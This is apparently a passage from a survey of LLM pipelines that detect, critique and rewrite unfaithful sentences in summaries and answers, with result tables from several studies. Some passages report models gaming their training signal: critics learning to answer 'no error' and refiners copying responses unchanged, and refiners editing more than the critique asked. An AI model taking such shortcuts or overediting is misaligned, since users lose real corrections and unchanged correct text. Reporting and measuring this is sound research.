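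The one exception is UltraChat with GPT-4 as the refiner, where both versions of SelFee raised the rating about twice as much as GPT-4's own critiques did. However, AlignScore rose by 0.07 with GPT-4's critiques and by at most 0.02 with SelFee's. SelFee's vague feedback may have prompted GPT-4 to look for errors itself, or GPT-4 may have made changes that raise its own rating but not AlignScore.

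### Does the critique describe the right error?

Error match measures the critic alone, whereas ratings of the rewrite also depend on the refiner. For every sentence that a TofuEval annotator marked as unfaithful, GPT-4 judges whether the critique describes the same error as the annotator's explanation, a different error, or no error. An error that the detector misses counts as "no error". The figures from Wadhwa and colleagues are percentages of the unfaithful sentences.

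| Critic | Sentences it reviews | Same error | Different error | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | All | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Flagged only | 58 | 6 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | Flagged only | 56 | 8 | 36 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | All | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | Flagged only | 58 | 6 | 36 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | Flagged only | 10 | 2 | 87 |
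| GPT-4, prompted | All | 76 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4, prompted | Flagged only | 61 | 1 | 38 |

The critics that review every sentence were trained on an even mix of faithful and unfaithful sentences. The correct output for every faithful sentence was "no error", while each unfaithful sentence required a different explanation several sentences long. The models learned to give the easy answer, "no error", almost every time. Critics trained only on unfaithful sentences had no such shortcut and matched 58% of the errors.

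Despite this failure, a small model may still be able to both judge and explain. Du and colleagues trained models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to do both, using 1.2 million examples that covered the whole range of scores, and the models' scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.94 or higher. Wadhwa and colleagues had only a few thousand responses. With a separate detector, their critic did not have to learn the harder combined task from so little data.

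GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern because it was better than MiniCheck at detecting errors. MiniCheck caught 64% of the unfaithful sentences in this set, so a critic given only flagged sentences could match at most 64%. GPT-4 matched 61%, or about 95% of the errors MiniCheck caught. When given every sentence, GPT-4 also found some of the errors MiniCheck had missed.

Error match does not establish that GPT-4 is the better choice without a detector, because it ignores faithful sentences. A critic that objected to every sentence could score 100% if its objections to the unfaithful ones were right. Without a detector, GPT-4's critiques led to changes in 92% of the summaries, although 57% were already correct. Many of those changes must have come from false alarms or needless rewording.

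The critic also receives false alarms when there is a detector. Only 54% of the sentences that MiniCheck flagged were unfaithful, so nearly half the time the critic had to explain an error that did not exist. The fine-tuned critics were trained only on unfaithful sentences. In samples of 50 critiques each, they suggested no change in only 2% and 4% of cases, compared with 20% for GPT-4. GPT-4's "no error" share was only two points above the detector's 36%, so it rejected few real errors, and most of the flags it rejected were probably false alarms. A critic that can disagree with the detector is therefore useful, but disagreeing does not raise its error match score.

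Error match does not measure whether the suggested fix is correct either. One summary assigned three missing sailors to the same squadron, when two belonged to the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan. The fine-tuned Llama 3 critic located the error but suggested replacing the squadron's name with itself. In another case, the source did not mention which Russian consulate the United States was closing, but the summary placed it in Washington. The fine-tuned Llama 2 critic objected correctly, but a refiner that followed its suggestion would introduce another unsupported claim. It suggested Saint Petersburg, the city where Russia was closing the American consulate.

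Wan and colleagues repeated the measurement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both halves of TofuEval. They compared the short reason a detector writes alongside its label, a separate critique of the sentences the detector flagged, and a separate critique of the sentences humans had marked as unfaithful. The last column reports runs that used two models. For the separate critiques, these models chose between the candidates they had written.

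| Critique | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason left over from detection | 54.0% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Separate critique, detector's labels | 67.1% | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| Separate critique, human labels | 95.1% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The gap between the last two rows comes almost entirely from detection. With the detector's labels, all three pairs had the same "no error" share, 29.3%, which suggests that the detector had missed the errors in those sentences. The critic could therefore explain at most the remaining 70.7%, and the best pair matched 69.5%. Human labels removed the misses and raised the score by 29.7 points, close to the 29.3% share. Given a sentence labeled as containing an error, a strong model can nearly always identify the error.

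A separate critique also describes the right error more often than the explanation the detector gives. When an error was reported, the best detector explanations described the right one 86% of the time and the best separate critiques 98%. Wan and colleagues attribute this to giving the model one task at a time. But the prompts also differed in that the detector had to explain itself within 50 words, while the critic had no word limit and had to name a span and a fix. Allowing a longer explanation at the detection step might close some of the gap without an extra model call.

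The measure is not very precise. Two of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons by hand. They agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.80 (1 is perfect) and with GPT-4o's judgments at an average of 0.61. Differences of one or two points between critics therefore mean little, but the gap of almost 30 points is too large for this imprecision to explain.

### Training a critic by the rewrites it produces

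Distillation trains a critic to imitate GPT-4, whether or not its critiques lead to better text. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) instead reward the critic when its critiques lead to better rewrites. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), has the critic write four critiques of an existing response. The model that wrote the response then produces five rewrites from each critique. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each rewrite with the original in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position.

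A rewrite earns 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The critique's reward, which Yu and colleagues call critique utility, is the average of these scores:

U(c) = (1/M) Σⱼ PS(yⱼ, y₀).

Here c is the critique, y₀ is the original response, yⱼ is one of the M rewrites and PS is the score for one comparison. A critique whose ten comparisons produce six wins, two ties and two losses has a utility of 0.7.

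Training makes useful critiques more likely and useless ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original critic. For each critique, the target is

log [p_new(c) / p_old(c)] = U(c)/β − log Z,

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the critique before and after training, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the four critiques. Suppose β is 1 and the four utilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Then Z is about 1.87, and the targets make the best critique 32% more likely and the worst 28% less likely. Training reduces the squared distance from these targets.

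The reward partly makes up for the weakness of error match. A critique that objects to a correct response scores below 0.5 if the rewrite makes the response worse. But leaving a correct response alone scores only 0.5, as a tie, so the critic still has an incentive to suggest an improvement that the judge might prefer. The judge assesses general quality as well as faithfulness.

Yu and colleagues trained five critics this way on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. No human had to rate critiques, but each critic required 160,000 rewrites and 320,000 comparisons. The table gives the average utility on new prompts, as judged by GPT-4. A score of 50 would mean the rewrites were no better than the originals.

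| Source of the critique | All five tasks | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct refinement) | 72.6 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, no critic training | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with RCO | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, no critic training | 82.2 | 87.8 |

Without critic training, the 8B model's critiques improved on direct refinement by only about three points. Training with RCO added another 8.5 points, and the 8B critic then scored higher than the 70B model overall, though not on summaries. Training on a judge's preferences between critiques lowered the score. RCO also helped on tests with known answers, where scoring doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. On grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 42% of the original answers were correct, compared with 58% after critiques from the untrained 8B critic and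 71% after critiques from the RCO-trained version.

The choice of judge made little difference unless the judge was poor. Final utility was between 82 and 84 with most judges, and the critic did about as well when it judged the rewrites itself.

A human evaluation of 200 responses helps explain why preferences between critiques are a poor training signal. People preferred the RCO critic's critiques in 38% of cases and the preference-trained critic's in 29.5%. The gap was much wider for the resulting rewrites, at 47.5% to 27%. The preference-trained critic often gave a more thorough analysis, which can impress a reader without helping the refiner, but its suggestions were vaguer. The RCO critic described concrete steps that the refiner could follow.

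CriticGen also relies on imitation, but on a much larger scale. One model writes a scoring guide of about eight criteria for the particular answer. Another takes one criterion at a time and writes a score, a reason, a suggestion and a new answer. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, and Du and colleagues kept only those for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score.

| Model | Improved | Unchanged | Degraded |
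|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 69.5% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| CriticGen, built on Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 20.1% | 6.7% |

Training cut the share of degraded answers by more than a third but increased the share of improved answers by less than four percentage points. It had a much larger effect on the model's suggestions, whose similarity to GPT-5's rose from 0.48 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with RCO, the critiques appeared to improve more than the rewrites did. Without this training, Ministral 3 14B improved about as many answers (73.8%), and Qwen2.5-32B degraded about as few (4.3%).

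GPT-5 also judged the rewrites, which may favour a model trained on GPT-5's examples. The judge scored each new answer only on the criterion that had prompted the change, so an answer that became clearer but introduced a wrong number could still count as improved. The true share of degraded answers may therefore be higher than 6.7%.

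## Rewriting: fixing the error and leaving the rest alone

In every pipeline the refiner receives the source document, the response and an instruction to make as few changes as possible. The rest of its input depends on the steps before it. Wadhwa and colleagues set up the four pipelines like this:

| Pipeline | Responses the refiner sees | Feedback | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | All | None | Fix any inconsistencies, or copy the response if there are none |
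| Detect-then-refine | Flagged only | None | Fix the inconsistencies |
| Critique-then-refine | All | A critique or "no error" for every sentence | Fix the errors in the feedback |
| Three-step pipeline | Flagged only | Critiques of the flagged sentences | Fix the errors in the feedback |

In detect-then-refine, the prompt does not identify the flagged sentence, so the refiner has to find the error again.

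The refiner should change little because most of a flagged response is usually correct, and every change could introduce an error. Small edits are also easier for a person to check. Wadhwa and colleagues use one sentence to ask the refiner for small edits. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) uses a much stricter prompt for grammar correction, which forbids paraphrase, changes of style and improvements in fluency, and requires any sentence without errors to be copied unchanged.

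### Replacing, softening and deleting

A refiner can replace an error with the right fact, soften the claim until the source supports it, or delete the claim. The table shows the result of each fix for the wrong closing date in the library example. The scores are invented but follow AlignScore's method of averaging over sentences. The other two sentences score 0.96 each.

| Edit | Sentence 2 | Its score | Average |
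|---|---|---|---|
| None | The library will close on 2 June. | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Replace | The library will close on 12 May. | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Soften | The library will close temporarily. | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Delete | – | – | 0.96 |

Deletion gets the highest score because the scoring doesn't penalize missing facts. But it produces the least useful summary, since the reader no longer learns that the library will close.

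Replacing the wrong date is the best choice here, because the minutes give the right one. Softening the wording is better when a claim is stated with too much certainty, and deleting is better when the source does not mention a detail.

### Whether refiners follow the critique

Wadhwa and colleagues read 50 TofuEval rewrites from each of three refiners and checked whether each error span had been fixed as the critique described. On average, GPT-4 carried out 92% of the feedback points, the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B 96% and the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B 69%. With only 50 rewrites each, the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 is too small to mean much. Llama 2's low figure may partly reflect its critiques, because each refiner worked with a critic built on the same model. A wrong suggestion also counts as a success if the refiner carries it out.

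The most common edit suggested in critiques from GPT-4 (24%) and Llama 3 (40%) was replacing a phrase. In critiques from Llama 2, it was replacing a whole sentence (38%), which risks changing more correct words.

The refiners made many word-level edits. The TofuEval summaries they changed averaged 53 words before editing. On average, Llama 3 inserted, deleted or substituted 22 words in each, GPT-4 33 and Llama 2 44. These counts overstate the change when a refiner only moves a phrase, and Wadhwa and colleagues judged from samples that the rewrites kept the meaning, style and structure of the originals. But on UltraChat, all three refiners shortened the responses they edited, from about 234 words to between 198 and 217, so some of the gain in faithfulness there may come from deletion.

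### Training a refiner

To fine-tune the small refiner models, Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each flagged training response using its own critiques. The refiners then learned to produce GPT-4's rewrite from the document, the response and the critiques.

This training helped the weaker model more. With critiques from the fine-tuned Llama 2 critic, an ordinary Llama 2 refiner lowered GPT-4's 1-to-5 rating of TofuEval summaries by 0.27, while the fine-tuned refiner raised it by 0.15. Llama 3, which could apparently follow a critique already, did slightly worse after training, with a gain of 0.33 instead of 0.39.

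Direct refinement and critique-then-refine have no detector, so their refiners also receive faithful responses. A refiner trained only on unfaithful responses would learn to change every response. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore trained these refiners on an equal mix of faithful and unfaithful responses, with an exact copy as the target output for each faithful one.

The models learned to copy responses even when they contained errors. In direct refinement, the fine-tuned Llama 3 returned 83% of TofuEval summaries unchanged and Llama 2 returned 95%, although only 57% were correct. On UltraChat, where 24% of the responses were correct, Llama 3 returned 91% unchanged and Llama 2 returned 99%. Copying is an easy way to do well in training, much as answering "no error" was for the critics.

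The copying examples are only part of the explanation. The refiner in detect-then-refine was trained only on unfaithful responses, yet with Llama 3 the pipeline still left 75% of TofuEval summaries unchanged. MiniCheck had flagged about half of the summaries, so the refiner must have returned about half of the flagged ones unchanged. In the three-step pipeline, it changed nearly all the flagged summaries. A critique seems to prompt a refiner to make changes as well as show it what to change.

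### Tagging errors

A model can mark the words to remove and their replacements instead of rewriting the text freely. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called FAVA to do this. FAVA corrects general factual claims without a fixed source document, so it retrieves five Wikipedia passages as evidence. It outputs the original text with each error tagged, along with the type of error and, where possible, a correction. A program can then apply the edits or show them to a person.

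FAVA sorts errors into six types. Two of them, a wrong name or date and a wrong relation between things, usually require changing only a phrase. For instance, Lionel Messi's birthday changes from June 12 to June 24. Mishra and colleagues remove the other four, which are wholly contradicted sentences, invented things, opinions and unverifiable claims. A summary could often keep an opinion by naming the speaker, so this scheme would delete more than necessary from a summary.

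For training data, ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted errors into correct passages, one type at a time, and tagged each error. Reversing the tags made the corrupted passage the input and the original the target. This produced about 35,000 examples without human labels.

The table shows the results of editing biographies, scored by FActScore, which breaks a text into simple facts and measures the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

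| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 62.7 | 43.9 |
| Llama 2 13B with retrieved passages | 58.7 | 48.6 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 |

The prompted editors made ChatGPT's biographies less accurate, even when given evidence. Mishra and colleagues found that ChatGPT confused the error types and labeled too many statements as contradictions or opinions. FAVA improved the accuracy of both sets of biographies, though some of the gain may come from removing facts rather than correcting them, since either can raise the percentage that are accurate.

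Trained taggers have stayed competitive at finding errors. *FRED* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, identified error types better than OpenAI's o3 on FAVA's data. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that tagging works best for simple deletions and replacements, and that a written critique better explains subtle errors that need a more complex rewrite.

### Searching over rewrites

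*LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) lets a model rewrite freely but does not always accept the result. A feedback model, trained on errors that people marked, lists the location, type and severity of each error. Google's PaLM 2 uses this list to rewrite the text, and the feedback model scores the new version. This repeats for up to ten rounds.

Accepting every rewrite can make the text worse, while accepting only improvements can leave the search stuck. Xu and colleagues use simulated annealing, which accepts some worse versions early on and fewer later. The probability of accepting a candidate c in place of the current text y is

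p(accept) = min(1, exp[(s(c) − s(y)) / (nT)]).

Here s is the score from the feedback model and n is a scaling constant, set to 4. The temperature T starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. A better candidate always replaces the current text. Suppose a minor error lowers the score by one point and a major error by five. In the first round, a candidate with one more minor error than the current text has a 73% chance of acceptance, and one with an extra major error has a 21% chance. By the tenth round, the chances are 45% and 2%.

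Professional translators compared the methods on English-to-German translations after five rounds. They preferred annealing to accepting every rewrite by 38% to 24%, and to accepting only improvements by 31% to 22%, with ties making up the rest.

Xu and colleagues also compared forms of feedback, using a single rewrite. They scored translations with MetricX, an automatic quality measure, and the other outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Neither metric measures faithfulness directly.

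| What the refiner is given | English to German | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 83.1 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| A request to improve the text | 78.9 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Notice that the text has an error | 83.3 | 21.6 | 29.1 |
| A quality score | 83.2 | 21.9 | 29.4 |
| Location, type and severity of each error | 83.5 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

The detailed list was best on all three tasks. The general request lowered the score for the German translations by 4.2 points, but it slightly raised the score for the 465 translations that the feedback model had flagged, from 77.0 to 77.1. Nearly all the harm was therefore to the other 1,572 translations, in which the feedback model had found nothing wrong. This is strong evidence for leaving text alone unless there is a specific reason to change it.

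### Masking and refilling

Diffusion language models offer a stricter form of minimal editing. They start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides. A pipeline can blank out only the suspect words and hold the rest fixed while the model fills in the blanks.

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) updates summaries that have gone out of date. A model summarised the first half of a text, and the pipeline corrected the summary against the whole text. The texts were everyday dialogues from DialogSum and invented news timelines from a new test set, StreamSum. A detector scores every token, the pipeline blanks the most doubtful ones, and the diffusion model LLaDA refills them. In the steered version, LLaDA develops four candidates at once and favours those closest to the source.

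Zou and colleagues compared this with a three-step pipeline built on Llama 3 8B and with writing a new summary. Edit distance runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete rewrite.

| Method | DialogSum, AlignScore | DialogSum, edit distance | StreamSum, AlignScore | StreamSum, edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 0.851 | 0 | 0.543 | 0 |
| Diffusion, steered | 0.879 | 0.09 | 0.690 | 0.31 |
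| Diffusion, one step | 0.847 | 0.02 | 0.635 | 0.36 |
| Three-step pipeline | 0.865 | 0.13 | 0.717 | 0.27 |
| New summary | 0.826 | 0.77 | 0.860 | 0.87 |

On DialogSum, steered diffusion was more faithful than the three-step pipeline, changed less of the summary and took about a third of the time. On StreamSum, the three-step pipeline was more faithful and changed less, but a new summary was far more faithful than either. Later reports in StreamSum often change several related facts at once, which local repair handles poorly. One-step repair took under half a second, but on StreamSum it lowered BLEURT, a measure of similarity in meaning to a reference summary, from 0.49 to 0.34.

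Blanking random words in the same DialogSum summaries selected for repair raised AlignScore to 0.873, about four-fifths of the full method's gain. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from steering the new words towards the source rather than from choosing which words to blank.

Refilling blanks in place is also awkward when the correction is longer or shorter than the error. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds actions for inserting and deleting tokens. In sample runs the model often restored a damaged text exactly, but it sometimes deleted too much. In one run, the model completed a stray "Ric" as "Richet" by overwriting the next word, "fiber".

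Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, find the doubtful words without a trained detector. They run a diffusion model eight times, filling the blanks in a different random order each time, and measure disagreement at each position i:

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v),

where pᵢ(v) is the share of runs that put token v there. If all eight runs agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two words, it is 0.69. OSCAR blanks the spans with the most disagreement and refills them, using retrieved evidence if there is any.

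On 500 TriviaQA quiz questions, OSCAR with LLaDA-8B corrected 57 wrong answers and broke 5 correct ones. On 500 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, it corrected 34 and broke 1. It rarely did damage, but it corrected only 23% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA and 11% on HotpotQA. For 38 of the 245 wrong TriviaQA answers and 63 of the 315 on HotpotQA, all eight runs had agreed on the error, so there was no disagreement to detect.

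Where the edits were made mattered more here than in the DialogSum test. Refilling random spans lowered the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 0.1 points, while the full method raised it by 6.1.

### How rewrites go wrong

Some refiners ignore part of the critique, as Llama 2 did with nearly a third of the feedback points. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that stronger models, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, also resisted external feedback. Confidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning did not explain this resistance, and changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

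A fix that matches the critique may not have been caused by it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 95.6% of planted problems with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model resolved 77.9% and 42.7%. The check by Wadhwa and colleagues did not include a comparison without feedback, so some of GPT-4's 92% may be edits it would have made anyway.

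Other refiners change more than the critique requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured this on computer programs with planted bugs, for which the smallest repair is known. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting repaired 82.3% of the programs, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7's. Some models added checks or reorganised calculations that already worked. Correctness tests do not reveal these changes, just as a faithfulness score does not reveal needless rewording in a summary.

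A rewrite can also introduce new errors, and smaller refiners generally do more damage. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra audit the DialogSum repairs. The audit found 0.33 new unsupported claims per summary after steered diffusion and 0.49 in newly written summaries. The repairs were still worthwhile overall, because they raised the share of fully supported summaries from 56% to 64%. But the 0.879 AlignScore came from repairing only the quarter of summaries that the detector rated most doubtful. Repairing every summary reduced the score to 0.858.

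A refiner may follow a wrong critique. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told models that their answers to chemistry problems were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. But this feedback gave no reasons, and a refiner with the source document and a full critique has more information to check.

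However, the three-step prompt does not include that check. It instructs the refiner to remove every error mentioned in the feedback, with no option to reject a critique. When a false alarm leads to a critique, a refiner that carries out 96% of the feedback will probably make the unnecessary change. Letting the refiner reject critiques might prevent some of these changes, but it might also ignore more correct critiques.

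## The four pipelines compared

The four pipelines use different combinations of the three steps. Two papers tested all four, and their results seem to conflict on how much a detector adds.

| Pipeline | Detector runs on | Critic runs on | Refiner runs on | Extra information for the refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | – | – | Every response | None |
| Detect-then-refine | Every sentence | – | Flagged responses | That there is an error, and perhaps the detector's reason |
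| Critique-then-refine | – | Every sentence | Every response | A critique or "no error" for each sentence |
| Three-step pipeline | Every sentence | Flagged sentences | Flagged responses | Critiques of the flagged sentences |

The second row includes "perhaps" because the papers may differ. In the version by Wadhwa and colleagues, the refiner is told only that the response contains an error. Wan and colleagues write that the detector's reasoning can serve as the critique, but they don't say whether it did in their detect-then-refine runs. They print one refiner prompt with a space for feedback and one without it for direct refinement, but none specifically for detect-then-refine.

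Other designs fall between these categories. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a detector that highlights unsupported words for the refiner and rechecks the summary after each rewrite.

### Results with Llama and GPT-4

Wadhwa and colleagues ran every pipeline with fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and with GPT-4 using prompts alone. MiniCheck was always the detector. The first table covers the 267 TofuEval summaries. The rating column gives the change in GPT-4's 1-to-5 rating.

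| Models | Pipeline | Rating | AlignScore | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Direct refinement | 0.00 | +0.01 | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Detect-then-refine | +0.22 | +0.04 | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | Critique-then-refine | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Three-step | +0.15 | +0.09 | 13% | 4% |
| Llama 3 | Direct refinement | +0.20 | +0.05 | 11% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | Detect-then-refine | +0.19 | +0.05 | 9% | 1% |
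| Llama 3 | Critique-then-refine | +0.04 | +0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | Three-step | +0.33 | +0.08 | 17% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | Direct refinement | +0.22 | +0.03 | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Detect-then-refine | +0.47 | +0.11 | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Critique-then-refine | +0.49 | +0.10 | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | Three-step | +0.53 | +0.10 | 21% | 2% |

The case for three steps is clearest with Llama 3, where the three-step pipeline was significantly better than the other three on rating, AlignScore and wins. With GPT-4, it was significantly better than direct refinement but not the other two. It had the largest rating gain, but detect-then-refine had a slightly higher AlignScore and critique-then-refine won more often. With Llama 2, detect-then-refine gained more on the rating, but the three-step pipeline gained about twice as much on AlignScore and won nearly twice as often.

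The 272 longer UltraChat responses gave less favourable results for the three-step pipeline.

| Models | Pipeline | Rating | AlignScore | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Direct refinement | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Detect-then-refine | +0.01 | +0.01 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Critique-then-refine | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Three-step | −0.10 | +0.03 | 7% | 9% |
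| Llama 3 | Direct refinement | +0.08 | +0.02 | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | Detect-then-refine | +0.08 | 0.00 | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | Critique-then-refine | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | Three-step | +0.04 | +0.06 | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | Direct refinement | +0.08 | +0.01 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Detect-then-refine | +0.27 | +0.04 | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Critique-then-refine | +0.28 | +0.09 | 21% | 4% |
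| GPT-4 | Three-step | +0.21 | +0.07 | 18% | 2% |

With Llama 2, the three-step pipeline worsened more responses than it improved. With Llama 3, it improved the rating less than direct refinement but won more than twice as often. With GPT-4, critique-then-refine led on rating, AlignScore and wins. Wadhwa and colleagues marked only the results that the three-step pipeline significantly beat, so their marks don't show whether these reversals could be due to chance.

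The GPT-4 results are easier to interpret alongside the share of responses that each pipeline changed.

| Pipeline with GPT-4 | TofuEval summaries changed | UltraChat responses changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 34% | 13% |
| Detect-then-refine | 51% | 76% |
| Critique-then-refine | 92% | 96% |
| Three-step | 49% | 75% |

In direct refinement, GPT-4 copied 87% of the UltraChat responses. In detect-then-refine, where the prompt gave no option to copy, it changed nearly everything MiniCheck had flagged. Some of the benefit of detection may therefore have come from removing the option to copy. Neither paper tried the useful control of giving the refiner every response and telling it that each one contains an error.

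On TofuEval, adding a detector to an already good critic cut the number of summaries changed by about half, with similar rating gains. Assuming that unchanged summaries always tied, the three-step pipeline's rewrites beat the originals about 43% of the time, compared with 27% for critique-then-refine. Making fewer changes matters when people want correct text to stay as it is.

Critique-then-refine may have done better on UltraChat for two reasons. MiniCheck flagged about three-quarters of the responses, so there was less correct text to protect. A critic that reviewed every sentence could also catch errors that MiniCheck had missed.

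### Results with GPT-4o and Claude

Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the versions available in October 2024. They tried several arrangements of each pipeline, some with one model at each step and others with two models or two copies of the same model. The table gives the best MiniCheck score for each pipeline, averaged over sentences, with the 1-to-5 rating for the same arrangement in parentheses.

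| Pipeline | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 74.4 (4.1) | 82.1 (3.6) | 77.6 (3.8) |
| Direct refinement | 78.3 (4.3) | 77.9 (3.7) | 76.7 (4.1) |
| Detect-then-refine | 77.8 (4.3) | 81.9 (3.7) | 78.3 (4.0) |
| Critique-then-refine | 81.7 (4.5) | 86.7 (4.0) | 80.8 (4.3) |
| Three-step | 82.4 (4.4) | 87.4 (3.9) | 81.5 (4.3) |

The critique made the largest difference. Adding it to detect-then-refine raised the best score by 4.6 points on MediaSum, 5.5 on MeetingBank and 3.2 on UltraChat. Adding a detector to critique-then-refine raised it by only 0.7 points on each dataset. Wan and colleagues do not mark any of these 0.7-point gains as significant. In the ratings, the three-step pipeline scored 0.1 lower than critique-then-refine on MediaSum and MeetingBank and the same on UltraChat.

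These scores are also each pipeline's best result from a different number of attempts. Wan and colleagues tried four arrangements of the three-step pipeline, three of critique-then-refine and two of each of the others, so the three-step pipeline had more chances to score high. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o alone at every step, but they did not report detect-then-refine with this setup.

| Pipeline with one GPT-4o per step | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
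|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Critique-then-refine | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Three-step | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |

The detector now adds 0.3, 1.5 and 0.5 points. The ratings are again mixed. The three-step pipeline is rated 0.1 lower on MediaSum, 0.1 higher on MeetingBank and 0.2 lower on UltraChat.

Direct refinement, a general request to fix inconsistencies, lowered the MiniCheck score on MeetingBank by more than five points. On UltraChat it lowered the score slightly but raised the rating from 3.8 to 4.0, so it is unclear whether it helped or harmed those responses. Refinement with a critique raised both measures on all three datasets.

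### Why the papers disagree about the detector

Most of the disagreement disappears when models of similar strength are compared. The strongest evidence for a detector comes from the fine-tuned Llama models. Adding a detector to critique-then-refine raised the rating gain on TofuEval from 0.04 to 0.33 with Llama 3, because the critic that reviewed every sentence had learned to write "no error" almost every time. With GPT-4, adding a detector raised the gain by 0.04 on TofuEval and lowered it by 0.07 on UltraChat. Wan and colleagues tested only strong models with prompts and also found a small effect.

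The choice of detector may matter too. Wadhwa and colleagues paired GPT-4 with MiniCheck, a separately trained model that makes different mistakes. In Wan and colleagues' single-model version, GPT-4o labels the sentences and then critiques the ones it flagged. A GPT-4o critic that reviews every sentence can already make much the same judgement, so a GPT-4o detector adds little information. The detector might still prevent needless edits, but Wan and colleagues did not report how many responses each pipeline changed.

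The results on detection without a critique are harder to reconcile. With GPT-4, detect-then-refine had more than twice the rating gain of direct refinement on the MediaSum half of TofuEval. Wan and colleagues found no improvement on their MediaSum sample, where the best scores were 77.8 with a detector and 78.3 without one. The prompts may explain the difference. If Wan and colleagues reused their direct-refinement prompt, the refiner could still copy a flagged summary. This is more likely than the refiner having received the detector's reasons, because more than half of those reasons described the right error and should have raised the scores.

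On MeetingBank, the detector seems to have helped by preventing harmful changes. Direct refinement lowered the score to 77.9 at best, while detect-then-refine kept it at 81.9, almost the same as the original. In the earlier GPT-4 tests, the refiner changed too little without a detector. On MeetingBank, GPT-4o seems to have changed too much without one, which lowered the MiniCheck score.

### An earlier test of critiques

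In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had already tested whether a critique was necessary. A model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, critiqued each answer against a written principle, and then revised it. In a simpler version, the model revised the answer without a critique. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained to judge harmlessness scored the revisions.

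For small models, revisions based on critiques scored higher than revisions made without them. For large models, the paper's text reports no noticeable difference, but a figure caption says the critiqued revisions were always slightly better. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

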